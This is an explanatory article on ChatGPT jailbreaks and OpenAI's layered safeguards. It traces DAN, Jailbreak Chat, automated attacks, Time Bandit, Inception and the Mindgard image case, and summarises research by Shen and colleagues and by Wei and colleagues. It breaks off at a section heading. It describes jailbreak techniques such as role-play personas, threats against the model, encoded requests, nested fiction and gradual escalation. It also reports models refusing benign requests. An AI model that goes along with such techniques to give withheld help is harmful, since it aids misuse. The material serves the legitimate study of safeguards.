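# ChatGPT jailbreaks and the limits of blocking information in deployed models

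## How ChatGPT withholds information, and what a jailbreak is

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an American company, released in November 2022. Its answers come from a large language model, a program that generates text. OpenAI intends ChatGPT to withhold some of what the model could produce, such as practical help with weapons, cyberattacks or planned violence. The company does this with several layers of protection, together called the safeguard stack. Users have looked for ways past these layers since the first release. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak.

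### From predicted text to an assistant that declines

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. An answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred such rounds. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

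P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that start out random. Pretraining gives them useful values. A training program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. A model can predict chemistry textbooks well only if its weights encode some chemistry, and this is how knowledge gets into them. Engineers don't enter the facts one by one, and the weights contain no list of facts from which they could delete one.

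OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained it on text from the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI filters this material before training, partly to reduce personal information and sexual content involving minors.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, turns it into an assistant. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) reports that developers usually train models for safety by fine-tuning them using human preferences and feedback from AI systems. When a question concerns a subject the developer wants to withhold, the preferred answer is a refusal, and refusal training raises the probability of the tokens that make up such an answer. Wei and colleagues point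 out that this training uses a smaller and less varied body of text than pretraining does.

A trained refusal can be partial. For example, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes an assistant that discusses the history of violent attacks, news about them and how to prevent them, but leaves out operational detail.

### One request on its way through the stack

OpenAI restricts some of the laboratory help that ChatGPT gives to users with ordinary accounts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of improving a method for growing a toxin. GPT-6 Astra dates from September 2026, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers newer models. OpenAI still uses a layered approach, which its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes as "defense in depth".

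The software first runs the prompt through a fast classifier, a separate model that labels text. The classifier checks whether the conversation involves biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, but this check does not yet assess harm. If the topic matches, the software marks the exchange for closer inspection.

Meanwhile, the language model receives the prompt in one long sequence of tokens that also contains the earlier conversation and standing instructions from OpenAI. If refusal training has worked, the most likely continuation is a refusal or a safe partial answer. The outcome depends on the model's weights and the exact wording of the whole sequence, and nobody at OpenAI looks at the request. OpenAI tested this layer by itself on biology prompts, scoring the safety of responses from 0 to 1. Astra scored 0.998 on severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use requests, which can serve honest research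 as well as harm.

If the model fails to refuse and starts to answer, other software inspects the answer. In higher-risk uses, detectors that monitor the model's internal activity can pause the output while another check runs. If the fast classifier flagged the topic, a second model compares the answer with OpenAI's written threat categories and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk one. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the user typically gets a warning or no answer, and OpenAI may also stop them from sharing the chat.

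The last layer concerns the user's account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists further detection tools that feed into it, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Trained reviewers may then assess flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour because, as OpenAI acknowledges, an automated system may detect a signal but miss the intent. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, refer the case for deeper investigation or find a violation. Sanctions range from a warning to a ban, which may extend to the same person's other accounts, and users can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

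Account review cannot take back an answer that someone has already read, but it is useful against people who need many attempts or many answers. OpenAI's rules prohibit attempts to circumvent the safeguards as well as the harmful uses themselves.

What the stack lets through also depends on who is asking. OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers high-risk. It loosens some restrictions for vetted researchers and security specialists but keeps the monitoring. In a test on writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a software flaw is usable), Astra completed 92% of the tasks with this special access and 2.4% without it, so it was capable of most of the tasks it failed to complete for ordinary users.

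### Two things that people call a filter

When ChatGPT declines, users tend to say that "the filter" stopped them. This lumps together two mechanisms that fail in different ways.

A refusal is text generated by the same weights that would have produced the answer, and anything in the conversation can make it more or less likely. A block comes from separate software, which uses a classifier to label the prompt or the answer and keeps the text from the user. The classifier does not also have to be helpful, and its developer can replace it without retraining the main model. OpenAI also offers developers who build on its models a free, standalone moderation model that labels text and images by category of harm. Those developers decide whether their application hides the content, sends it to a reviewer or acts against the account.

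Strictly speaking, only the classifier is a "content filter". Detectors that read the main model's internal activity are a slightly less clear case, because they depend on that model and OpenAI has to train new ones for each model. They still count as classifiers because they judge the answer rather than write it.

Test results depend on whether testers attack the model alone or the whole product. Before GPT-5.5 launched, expert testers attacked its biological safeguards, and with sustained work they got the model to give answers it should have refused. OpenAI reports that the classifier behind the model recognised the high-priority cases, and that the final stack blocked all the severe jailbreaks the testers had found and verified. This is the company's account of its own product. Many published figures on jailbreaks, including the main series in the Astra card, come from the bare model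 with the production classifiers switched off, so they understate what an attacker has to overcome in ChatGPT.

OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers, with the stated aim of making their failures less correlated. The classifiers would add little protection if inputs that got past the refusals tended to get past the classifiers too.

Refusals and blocks are forms of suppression, which means making a model unlikely to output information it may still hold. Removal means changing a model, or training it from the start, so that it does not hold the information.

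### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. In Wei and colleagues' more formal definition, an attacker takes a prompt P that the model has learned to refuse and submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to P. The attacker works through the chat window and cannot see the weights or training data or change the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. The model may refuse or give an on-topic answer, or the result may be unclear, for instance because the model misunderstood P′.

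The 2023 scheme does not measure the quality of the answer. Later testing often does, because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model less capable. For Astra, OpenAI had outside testers measure how much prohibited material a jailbreak gave access to, and then how far the model's abilities dropped while it was in use. A jailbreak that produces garbled or wrong instructions would count fully under the 2023 scheme but for little in the Astra tests.

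A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most or all of the blocked requests in a category without being redesigned for each. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test. An attacker has to do the work of finding such a method only once. Universal jailbreaks also weaken an argument that OpenAI partly relies on. The company is less worried about a single answer slipping past one layer because it hypothesizes that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. That is reasonable for a long laboratory project, but a universal jailbreak can supply the repeated help, at least until account review catches the user. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive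 to find.

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though news reports often confuse them. The attacker hides instructions in third-party text, such as a web page or an email, that ChatGPT reads for a user. The text enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request, and the model may follow the hidden instructions, for example by sending private data elsewhere. The user is usually the victim, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. OpenAI calls this kind of attack "indirect" prompt injection. It also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override instructions from OpenAI or an app's developer, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

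Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT sends it text, as every user does, and does not gain access to OpenAI's servers, other people's conversations or the model's weights. Stealing the weights would be a conventional computer crime, and OpenAI guards against it with standard security measures such as access controls and network monitoring.

Finally, an answer that looks alarming may not break any of OpenAI's rules. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 scored lower on hateful content than its predecessor. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies permit. A screenshot of ChatGPT discussing a grim subject therefore doesn't show that a safeguard failed unless OpenAI meant to withhold the answer.

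### Two error rates

A safeguard can let through what it should stop, and it can stop what it should let through.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help. If testers apply one attack to 200 requests that ChatGPT should refuse, and 10 of them produce the help, the rate is 10/200, or 5%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why testers have to report the number of attempts along with the rate. In one of its tests, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in every allowed attempt.

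An attack success rate applies only to the kind of attack tested. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports that the average rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those attacks tried to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which competitors could use to train a copy, so the figures don't measure how easily either model gives forbidden answers.

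The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that a classifier wrongly flags. Because most traffic is harmless, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. For example, if a classifier flags 500 of 100,000 harmless messages, its false positive rate is 0.5%. If it also catches 95 of 100 disallowed messages, then 500 of its 595 flags, or 84%, are on harmless messages.

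Stricter safeguards tend to stop more harmful requests but also block more benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using both harmful and benign biology requests. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also failed to allow 4.7% of the benign requests, up from 1%. Both figures for Astra include the model's own refusals as well as the classifiers' blocks, so 4.7% is the error rate of the whole system on benign requests, not the false positive rate of the classifiers alone.

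OpenAI made a similar tradeoff in cybersecurity two months later. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company tightened the default restrictions on GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate research into software flaws. The new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra was for cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI's rules permit.

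## ChatGPT jailbreaks from 2022 to 2026 and how OpenAI responded

Users began to jailbreak ChatGPT almost immediately after OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*. On Reddit forums, people showed one another how to make the chatbot behave like a computer terminal or discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in the voice of a spiteful teenager. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to voice controversial opinions, repeat stereotypes or help with crimes, and many users just wanted to test those limits.

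### DAN and its successors

In December 2022 a 22-year-old college student, who gave his name only as Walker, posted the best-known early jailbreak. Users asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who was supposedly exempt from OpenAI's rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), ChatGPT responded as DAN by giving its thoughts on Hitler, answering a question about torture, naming the CIA as President Kennedy's killer, and predicting to the minute when machine intelligence would outgrow human control. OpenAI clearly meant to withhold some of these answers, but others were made up, so the jailbreak did not necessarily reveal facts that OpenAI had hidden.

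Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked on certain questions, including some about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had stepped in, but they could not confirm it because the company declined to comment on DAN and tended not to discuss how it dealt with particular loopholes. OpenAI could have reacted that fast, since Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, had said in December that it was updating ChatGPT's model every week.

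Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and numbered the new versions, starting with "DAN 2.0". According to Walker, telling ChatGPT to pretend was eventually no longer enough. DAN 5.0, from February 2023, therefore added a game with penalties for leaving the role and a threat to end ChatGPT's existence. Users could not carry out the threat, but many people reported that the prompt worked, since the model continues a text with whatever reply fits it. DAN 5.0 went viral, unlike the original post.

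Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions that same month, told The Washington Post that many safeguards felt "tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities". His criticism applies to suppression in general. OpenAI's response to DAN did not address it, because the company appears to have made one way of asking less effective and users then found another.

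### The public collections of 2023

Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected prompts from Reddit and other forums along with some of his own. Visitors could submit prompts, try them out and vote on how well they worked. Albert told Metz that his newsletter about jailbreaks had several thousand followers by April (*Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, 2023).

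Voting made it a little easier to find a working jailbreak, because users no longer had to invent one or search a forum thread for the version that still worked that week. OpenAI could read the same page, which gave it a ranked list of what to fix next.

The requests on record from this period range from trivial to worrying. ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock, but it complied when it played the user's wicked accomplice. Albert also obtained directions for building weapons. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used a jailbreak to get a forecast of the winner of a college basketball tournament, which ChatGPT had been reluctant to give. (It picked the wrong team.)

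An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme that would pay outsiders to find weak spots.

OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, which it said had stronger restrictions than its predecessors. The accomplice prompt worked on GPT-4 only occasionally, but a Jailbreak Chat user soon sent Albert another prompt that presented the request as a translation job. Albert said this one could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for a petrol bomb.

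People wrote jailbreaks by hand until July 2023, when a research group showed how to generate them automatically. Its program produced strings of text that looked like nonsense, and adding one to a forbidden question made many chatbots, including ChatGPT, answer it. Science News Explores reports that developers quickly found ways to block prompts containing such gibberish. By October a team at the University of Maryland had built AutoDAN, a tool that generated jailbreaks in readable language, which are harder to detect. GPT-4 resisted these especially well compared with other chatbots. *Don't Listen To Me* (March 2024) also describes a prototype for generating jailbreaks automatically, based partly on a study of how 92 people with varied expertise wrote them.

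### How many there were, and how well they worked

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how common jailbreaks were and how long they survived, which anecdotes about single prompts can't show. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

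Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept refining and posting them for more than 100 days. The most active of these shared 36 prompts over 250 days and moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to newer models as they appeared.

Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording. More than 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. In their data, the group around the original DAN prompt lasted from 8 January to 11 October 2023, and they suggest that OpenAI's repeated patching may have ended it. One highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days.

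Some jailbreaks may have lasted because their users kept them private. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Counts of public jailbreaks therefore exclude any that were never shared outside private groups.

To test how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest groups and combined each prompt with 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policies restricted. They gave the model each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question, and as a failure if it refused or discussed the subject only in general terms.

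On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best single prompt reached 99.8%. Not all of the successes can be credited to the jailbreaks, because the model also answered 41% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly. The usage policies were rules for users, and OpenAI had evidently not trained the model to refuse everything they prohibited. For example, ChatGPT answered 96.7% of direct questions on political lobbying. The results for illegal activity show the effect of jailbreaks more clearly. Direct questions on that topic succeeded 5.3% of the time, the average jailbreak 51.7%, and the best one every time.

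The same tests qualify OpenAI's claim about GPT-4. Its stronger restrictions made it refuse more direct questions about illegal activity than GPT-3.5 did, but gave it no general advantage against the jailbreak prompts then in circulation. GPT-4 answered only 1.3% of these questions when asked directly, but 54.4% when a jailbreak prompt came first, slightly more than GPT-3.5. Across all 13 areas, both models answered an average of 68.5% of questions with a jailbreak prompt.

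Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, which shows what eight months of updates did.

| GPT-3.5 version | Direct question | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Small groups, average | Small groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
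| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The jailbreaks' success rate barely changed until June, then fell sharply. OpenAI had not announced a new defence, so the researchers looked for one by attaching the failed jailbreak prompts to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is. The November model refused these too, apparently because it was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. The researchers concluded that OpenAI may have added an undisclosed safeguard. By November, users who pasted in an old jailbreak were less likely to get an answer than those who just asked.

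The safeguard was much weaker against reworded prompts. Automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, depending on the method. Changing one word in ten raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's rate. Still, 38.8% is well below the spring figure of 68.5%, so the patch kept much of its effect even against people who knew how to work around it.

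They also tried OpenAI's separate moderation model on the answers. It would have cut the success rate by 43 percentage points for the best prompts but only 9 for the average prompt. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations. When they submitted the paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the findings.

### From single prompts to whole conversations

Most of these jailbreaks were long texts that a user pasted in at the start. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described a different method, called Crescendo, in which a user sends a series of harmless-looking messages that gradually steer the model towards something it would refuse if asked outright. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's finding that this could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. No single message has to contain anything that a patch for a known prompt would block.

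Dave Kuszmar discovered a gradual jailbreak of this sort, called "Time Bandit", in ChatGPT itself. It placed the conversation in a past historical period, and GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models at the time, then gave help that OpenAI meant to withhold, for instance with weapons, drugs or malicious software. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that publishes warnings about software flaws, notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC published the details six weeks later in *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025).

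When CERT/CC reproduced the attack, ChatGPT removed the tester's message from the screen, stated that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. This happened several times in a row. Some part of the product had therefore flagged the request as forbidden, but this did not stop the answer. One version of the attack also worked without logging in, which leaves account review, the last layer of the safeguard stack, with very little to act on.

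OpenAI thanked the person who reported the flaw, and CERT/CC recorded it as mitigated. OpenAI did not explain the fix in its statement, and CERT/CC did not report testing variants of the jailbreak afterwards.

In April 2025 CERT/CC published a second warning, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Kuszmar had reported one of the two, "Inception", which placed one fictional scenario inside another. It worked on ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. Jacob Liddle had reported the other, which sought a forbidden answer by asking the model how it should not reply. It worked on all of these except Meta AI.

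"Inception" got past the safeguards of services from all eight companies with almost no change in wording, which CERT/CC took as a sign of systemic weakness. If OpenAI alone patched the flaw, the same request could therefore still work on a competitor's service. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to produce phishing messages or malicious code.

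It also reported that affected companies had altered their services, without saying what each had done. The published record included a statement only from DeepSeek, which classed the matter as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The centre had notified OpenAI on 6 March but had received no statement from it by the last revision. There is no record of whether a variant of either jailbreak worked on ChatGPT after the changes.

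More than two years after DAN, "Inception" still worked by asking a model to imagine a situation in which the rules did not hold. OpenAI had presumably trained ChatGPT against many such prompts by then, but had not made it immune to fictional scenarios in general.

### The Mindgard case

The best documented episode of 2026 involves image generation. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) described the safety measures for a new image model. OpenAI kept the foundations of the previous model's safety stack and added safeguards for new risks. OpenAI's policies for ChatGPT prohibit sexual violence, and ChatGPT is not supposed to produce extreme gore except in contexts such as science, news or art.

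In May, Mindgard, a British company that does red-teaming (authorised attempts to break safeguards to find their weaknesses), told OpenAI that a small change to a widely shared prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. The prompt contained no request for anything forbidden. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) adds that people had originally used such prompts to make humorous pictures. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, the BBC reviewed examples made with GPT-5.4. These showed artificial adults, including a man with a severe head injury and a frightened young woman who was tied up and gagged.

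Mindgard says that OpenAI first replied with an automated message. Its researchers believe the company then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block with minor changes. After the BBC contacted OpenAI for a report that appeared in June, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The researchers then said that further small changes still produced disturbing images. OpenAI also said it had fixed an earlier problem, in which ChatGPT could put real people's faces on nude bodies, but Mindgard says it produced a new example with another method.

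Most of this account comes from Mindgard, which sells security testing and so gains from such findings. However, the BBC saw the images, and OpenAI indirectly confirmed the problem by saying that it had investigated and responded. In its reported statements, OpenAI neither accepted nor denied that the second fix had failed.

In July, Mindgard showed that its jailbreak also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports a video demonstration from the weekend before publication. When the journalists tried the prompt themselves, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true because the output varies between attempts, so a single screenshot or failed trial is poor evidence of how often a jailbreak works.

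This case doesn't fit the usual description of a jailbreak well. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, an attacker disguises a forbidden request, but here the instruction looked innocent and only its result was forbidden. A filter that reads the prompt can detect little in such a text, so the problem has to be caught in the image itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, which covers a later and more realistic image model, describes safeguards at both the prompt and the image layers. Greater realism makes the image layer more important, because OpenAI expects that without safeguards the model could produce more convincing deepfakes of real people.

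The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published the first version of a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kumari, the method should help developers decide which weaknesses need attention. A shared scale might help with reports like Mindgard's, which received an automated reply, though this first version covers cybersecurity, not images.

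Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for users with very sensitive data, had a different kind of flaw. The setting is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, the hidden instructions in outside text that the previous section distinguished from jailbreaks. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a preview window in ChatGPT that let pop-ups escape the restrictions. OpenAI patched the flaw on its own servers. Headlines about a ChatGPT "bypass" also covered this flaw, but nobody obtained forbidden answers through it.

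### What harm is on record

Testers and hobbyists were behind nearly all of the episodes so far, and they mostly just showed that they could get blocked material. OpenAI's reports on malicious accounts describe people with worse intentions.

The report of 8 October 2026 covers covert influence campaigns, for which OpenAI banned accounts traced to Russia and Iran. The Russian operators had run a fake research centre in Latin America with real employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a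 Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI placed the campaign in the second-highest category of a scale for the impact of influence operations, the first campaign it had rated that high. OpenAI could not corroborate all of the operators' claims, and some were false. The operators had asked the chatbot to help find incidents they could take credit for.

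ChatGPT's role in this was fairly routine. The Russian operators used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to generate fake material. The Iranian accounts used it to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names, and about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. An operator would hardly need a jailbreak for this, because a request to edit an article or draft a covering letter looks the same whoever sends it. The harm lay in the false identity behind the request, which a model trained to refuse harmful requests can't easily detect but investigators can find by examining the account. The operators' own reports also helped to expose them.

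In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* lists romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls among the operation's uses of ChatGPT. A single affectionate message or investment pitch may contain nothing that a filter would recognise as part of a crime.

These cases show that people did harm with ChatGPT's help, but not that the harm depended on a jailbreak. Linking a particular injury to a jailbreak would require showing what ChatGPT refused, how the person got around the refusal, and that the resulting answer affected what happened next. OpenAI holds the conversations that could settle the first two points, and outsiders usually see them only if the company or a court releases them.

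Axios mentions a lawsuit against SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the model created deepfake child sexual abuse material without the consent of the people depicted. The claim is untested and does not concern an OpenAI product, and the article does not connect it with Mindgard's prompt. SpaceXAI did not respond to the journalists' request for comment.

### Fixing a wording and fixing a class

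The DAN patches and the first block in the Mindgard case seem to have targeted particular wordings. Users could restore the effect with small changes, and OpenAI then had to find the new version. The November 2023 safeguard was broader, since it pushed about 70% of the tested prompts from the large groups below a 10% success rate at once. But the refusals to add 1 and 1 suggest that it also responded to familiar text, and rewording the prompts restored some of their success.

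Only the nonsense strings of July 2023 clearly gave developers a whole class of prompts to block. Ordinary users hardly ever type such strings, so a filter can reject everything that looks like them and inconvenience almost nobody. Attackers had to switch to readable text, which made their attacks somewhat less effective, as GPT-4 held up well against the readable jailbreaks that AutoDAN produced.

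Role-play jailbreaks are harder to block. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary requests for games and stories. OpenAI could probably stop many of them by having ChatGPT refuse to play characters, but novelists, teachers and teenagers would lose a feature the company wants to offer. Additional refusal training can also interfere with legitimate uses. Furong Huang, whose laboratory built AutoDAN, told Science News Explores that the numbers inside a model are all connected, so a change meant to stop jailbreaks can disrupt something else. Her team was collecting innocent questions that chatbots wrongly refuse, such as how best to kill a mosquito.

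Public sources don't show how broad the fixes were for "Time Bandit" and the two jailbreaks of April 2025. OpenAI said its second fix in the Mindgard case covered a type of prompt, but Mindgard's later examples count against that claim if Mindgard described them accurately.

The record may also make patches look less effective than they are. Journalists hear about the variants that get through, while a fix that works leaves nothing to report and a prompt that stops working disappears from the forums. But the record also misses some failures, because people keep some jailbreaks to themselves and OpenAI can't learn about those from public posts. Nobody outside the company can say how far the two errors offset each other.

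The Lockdown Mode flaw was an ordinary software bug. The preview window had a permission it should not have had, and a programmer could find and change it. When ChatGPT plays a forbidden role, there is no single faulty permission to correct, because the same weights also let it write a villain for a novel.

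## Trained refusals and why they give way

Refusal training makes declining the most likely reply to certain requests, but DAN and many later jailbreaks overcame this tendency. Researchers have investigated why by comparing how well different attacks work and, in models with public weights, by measuring the models' internal activity.

### How refusal training works

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce sample answers written by people or other models. For requests the model should decline, the sample answer is a refusal.

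Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often another model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. On its own, this process can drive the model towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers add terms that hold it back. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, its training maximises

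R − β × D − γ × L

where R is the grader's score, D measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and L is its average penalty on ordinary pretraining text. The developer chooses β and γ. A well-placed refusal raises R, but training also penalises the model for drifting away from its earlier habits, and those include continuing a text in the most natural way.

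OpenAI's newer models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI says this helps them follow its written policies and resist attempts to bypass them. For GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals, the company used real user traffic, synthetic examples, and mixtures of the two, built around threat scenarios.

The training also has to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or the model will refuse too much. On benign biology prompts, OpenAI's score for avoiding needless refusals rose from 0.917 for GPT-5.5 to 0.989 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0.978 for Astra. That drop came with a gain on severe requests, where the score rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra.

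This training uses examples to teach the model a tendency to refuse, rather than installing a rule that it looks up. The model has to extend that tendency to requests the examples did not cover.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why trained refusals fail. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that the developer trains the model towards several goals, and a prompt can make those goals conflict.

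Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline sports forecasts and also to obey instructions about format. A user asks for a one-word answer, the name of the team that will win on Saturday. The model can't follow the format without making the forecast, because a polite refusal is longer than one word. Training rewarded both habits, so the reply depends on which is stronger for this wording.

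Mismatched generalization, the other failure, arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than refusal training. Suppose the same model learned from English examples to decline requests for forecasts, and also learned Icelandic during pretraining. A user who asks in Icelandic may get a forecast, because the model understands the question but hasn't learned to decline it in that language.

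A model can fail in the first way even after refusal training on thousands of similar requests. The second failure occurs when the training included too few such requests, or none. More examples should therefore help with the Icelandic question, but they would not remove the conflict over the one-word answer.

### The 2023 experiment

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks from each principle and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all released in March or April 2023. They used 32 harmful requests, taking all 16 harmful examples from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and another 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the developers had already worked on requests like these. The researchers compared 30 methods, including a control that simply asked the question, and labelled 2,970 answers by hand.

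The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered.

| Class of attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening for the answer | 22% | 0% |
| Limits on wording that rule out typical refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Encoded request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of simple attacks | 94% | 84% |
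| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The control versions are more informative than the high scores because they show that the effect depended on what the instructions required, as the theory of competing objectives predicts, and not just on the presence of extra text. When the researchers replaced the prescribed opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4's rate fell from 22% to 6%, or from seven requests to two. When they reversed the limits on wording to invite an apology, the rate fell from 25% to zero.

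The researchers tested the three strongest attacks further, on 317 requests written by GPT-4 that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer directly. To avoid fitting the attacks to the test, they did not look at the requests until they had collected the data. The best attack succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude.

Claude's zeros in the table suggest that Anthropic had trained it specifically against role-play. It even refused a harmless control question attached to a role-play prompt, much as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1. But this training did not carry over to encoded text or to combinations of attacks.

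These models are now obsolete, and the attacks' success rates against them don't apply to current models. The experiment also gave only indirect evidence for the two explanations, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because they could not examine the weights of GPT-4 or Claude.

### The first words of an answer

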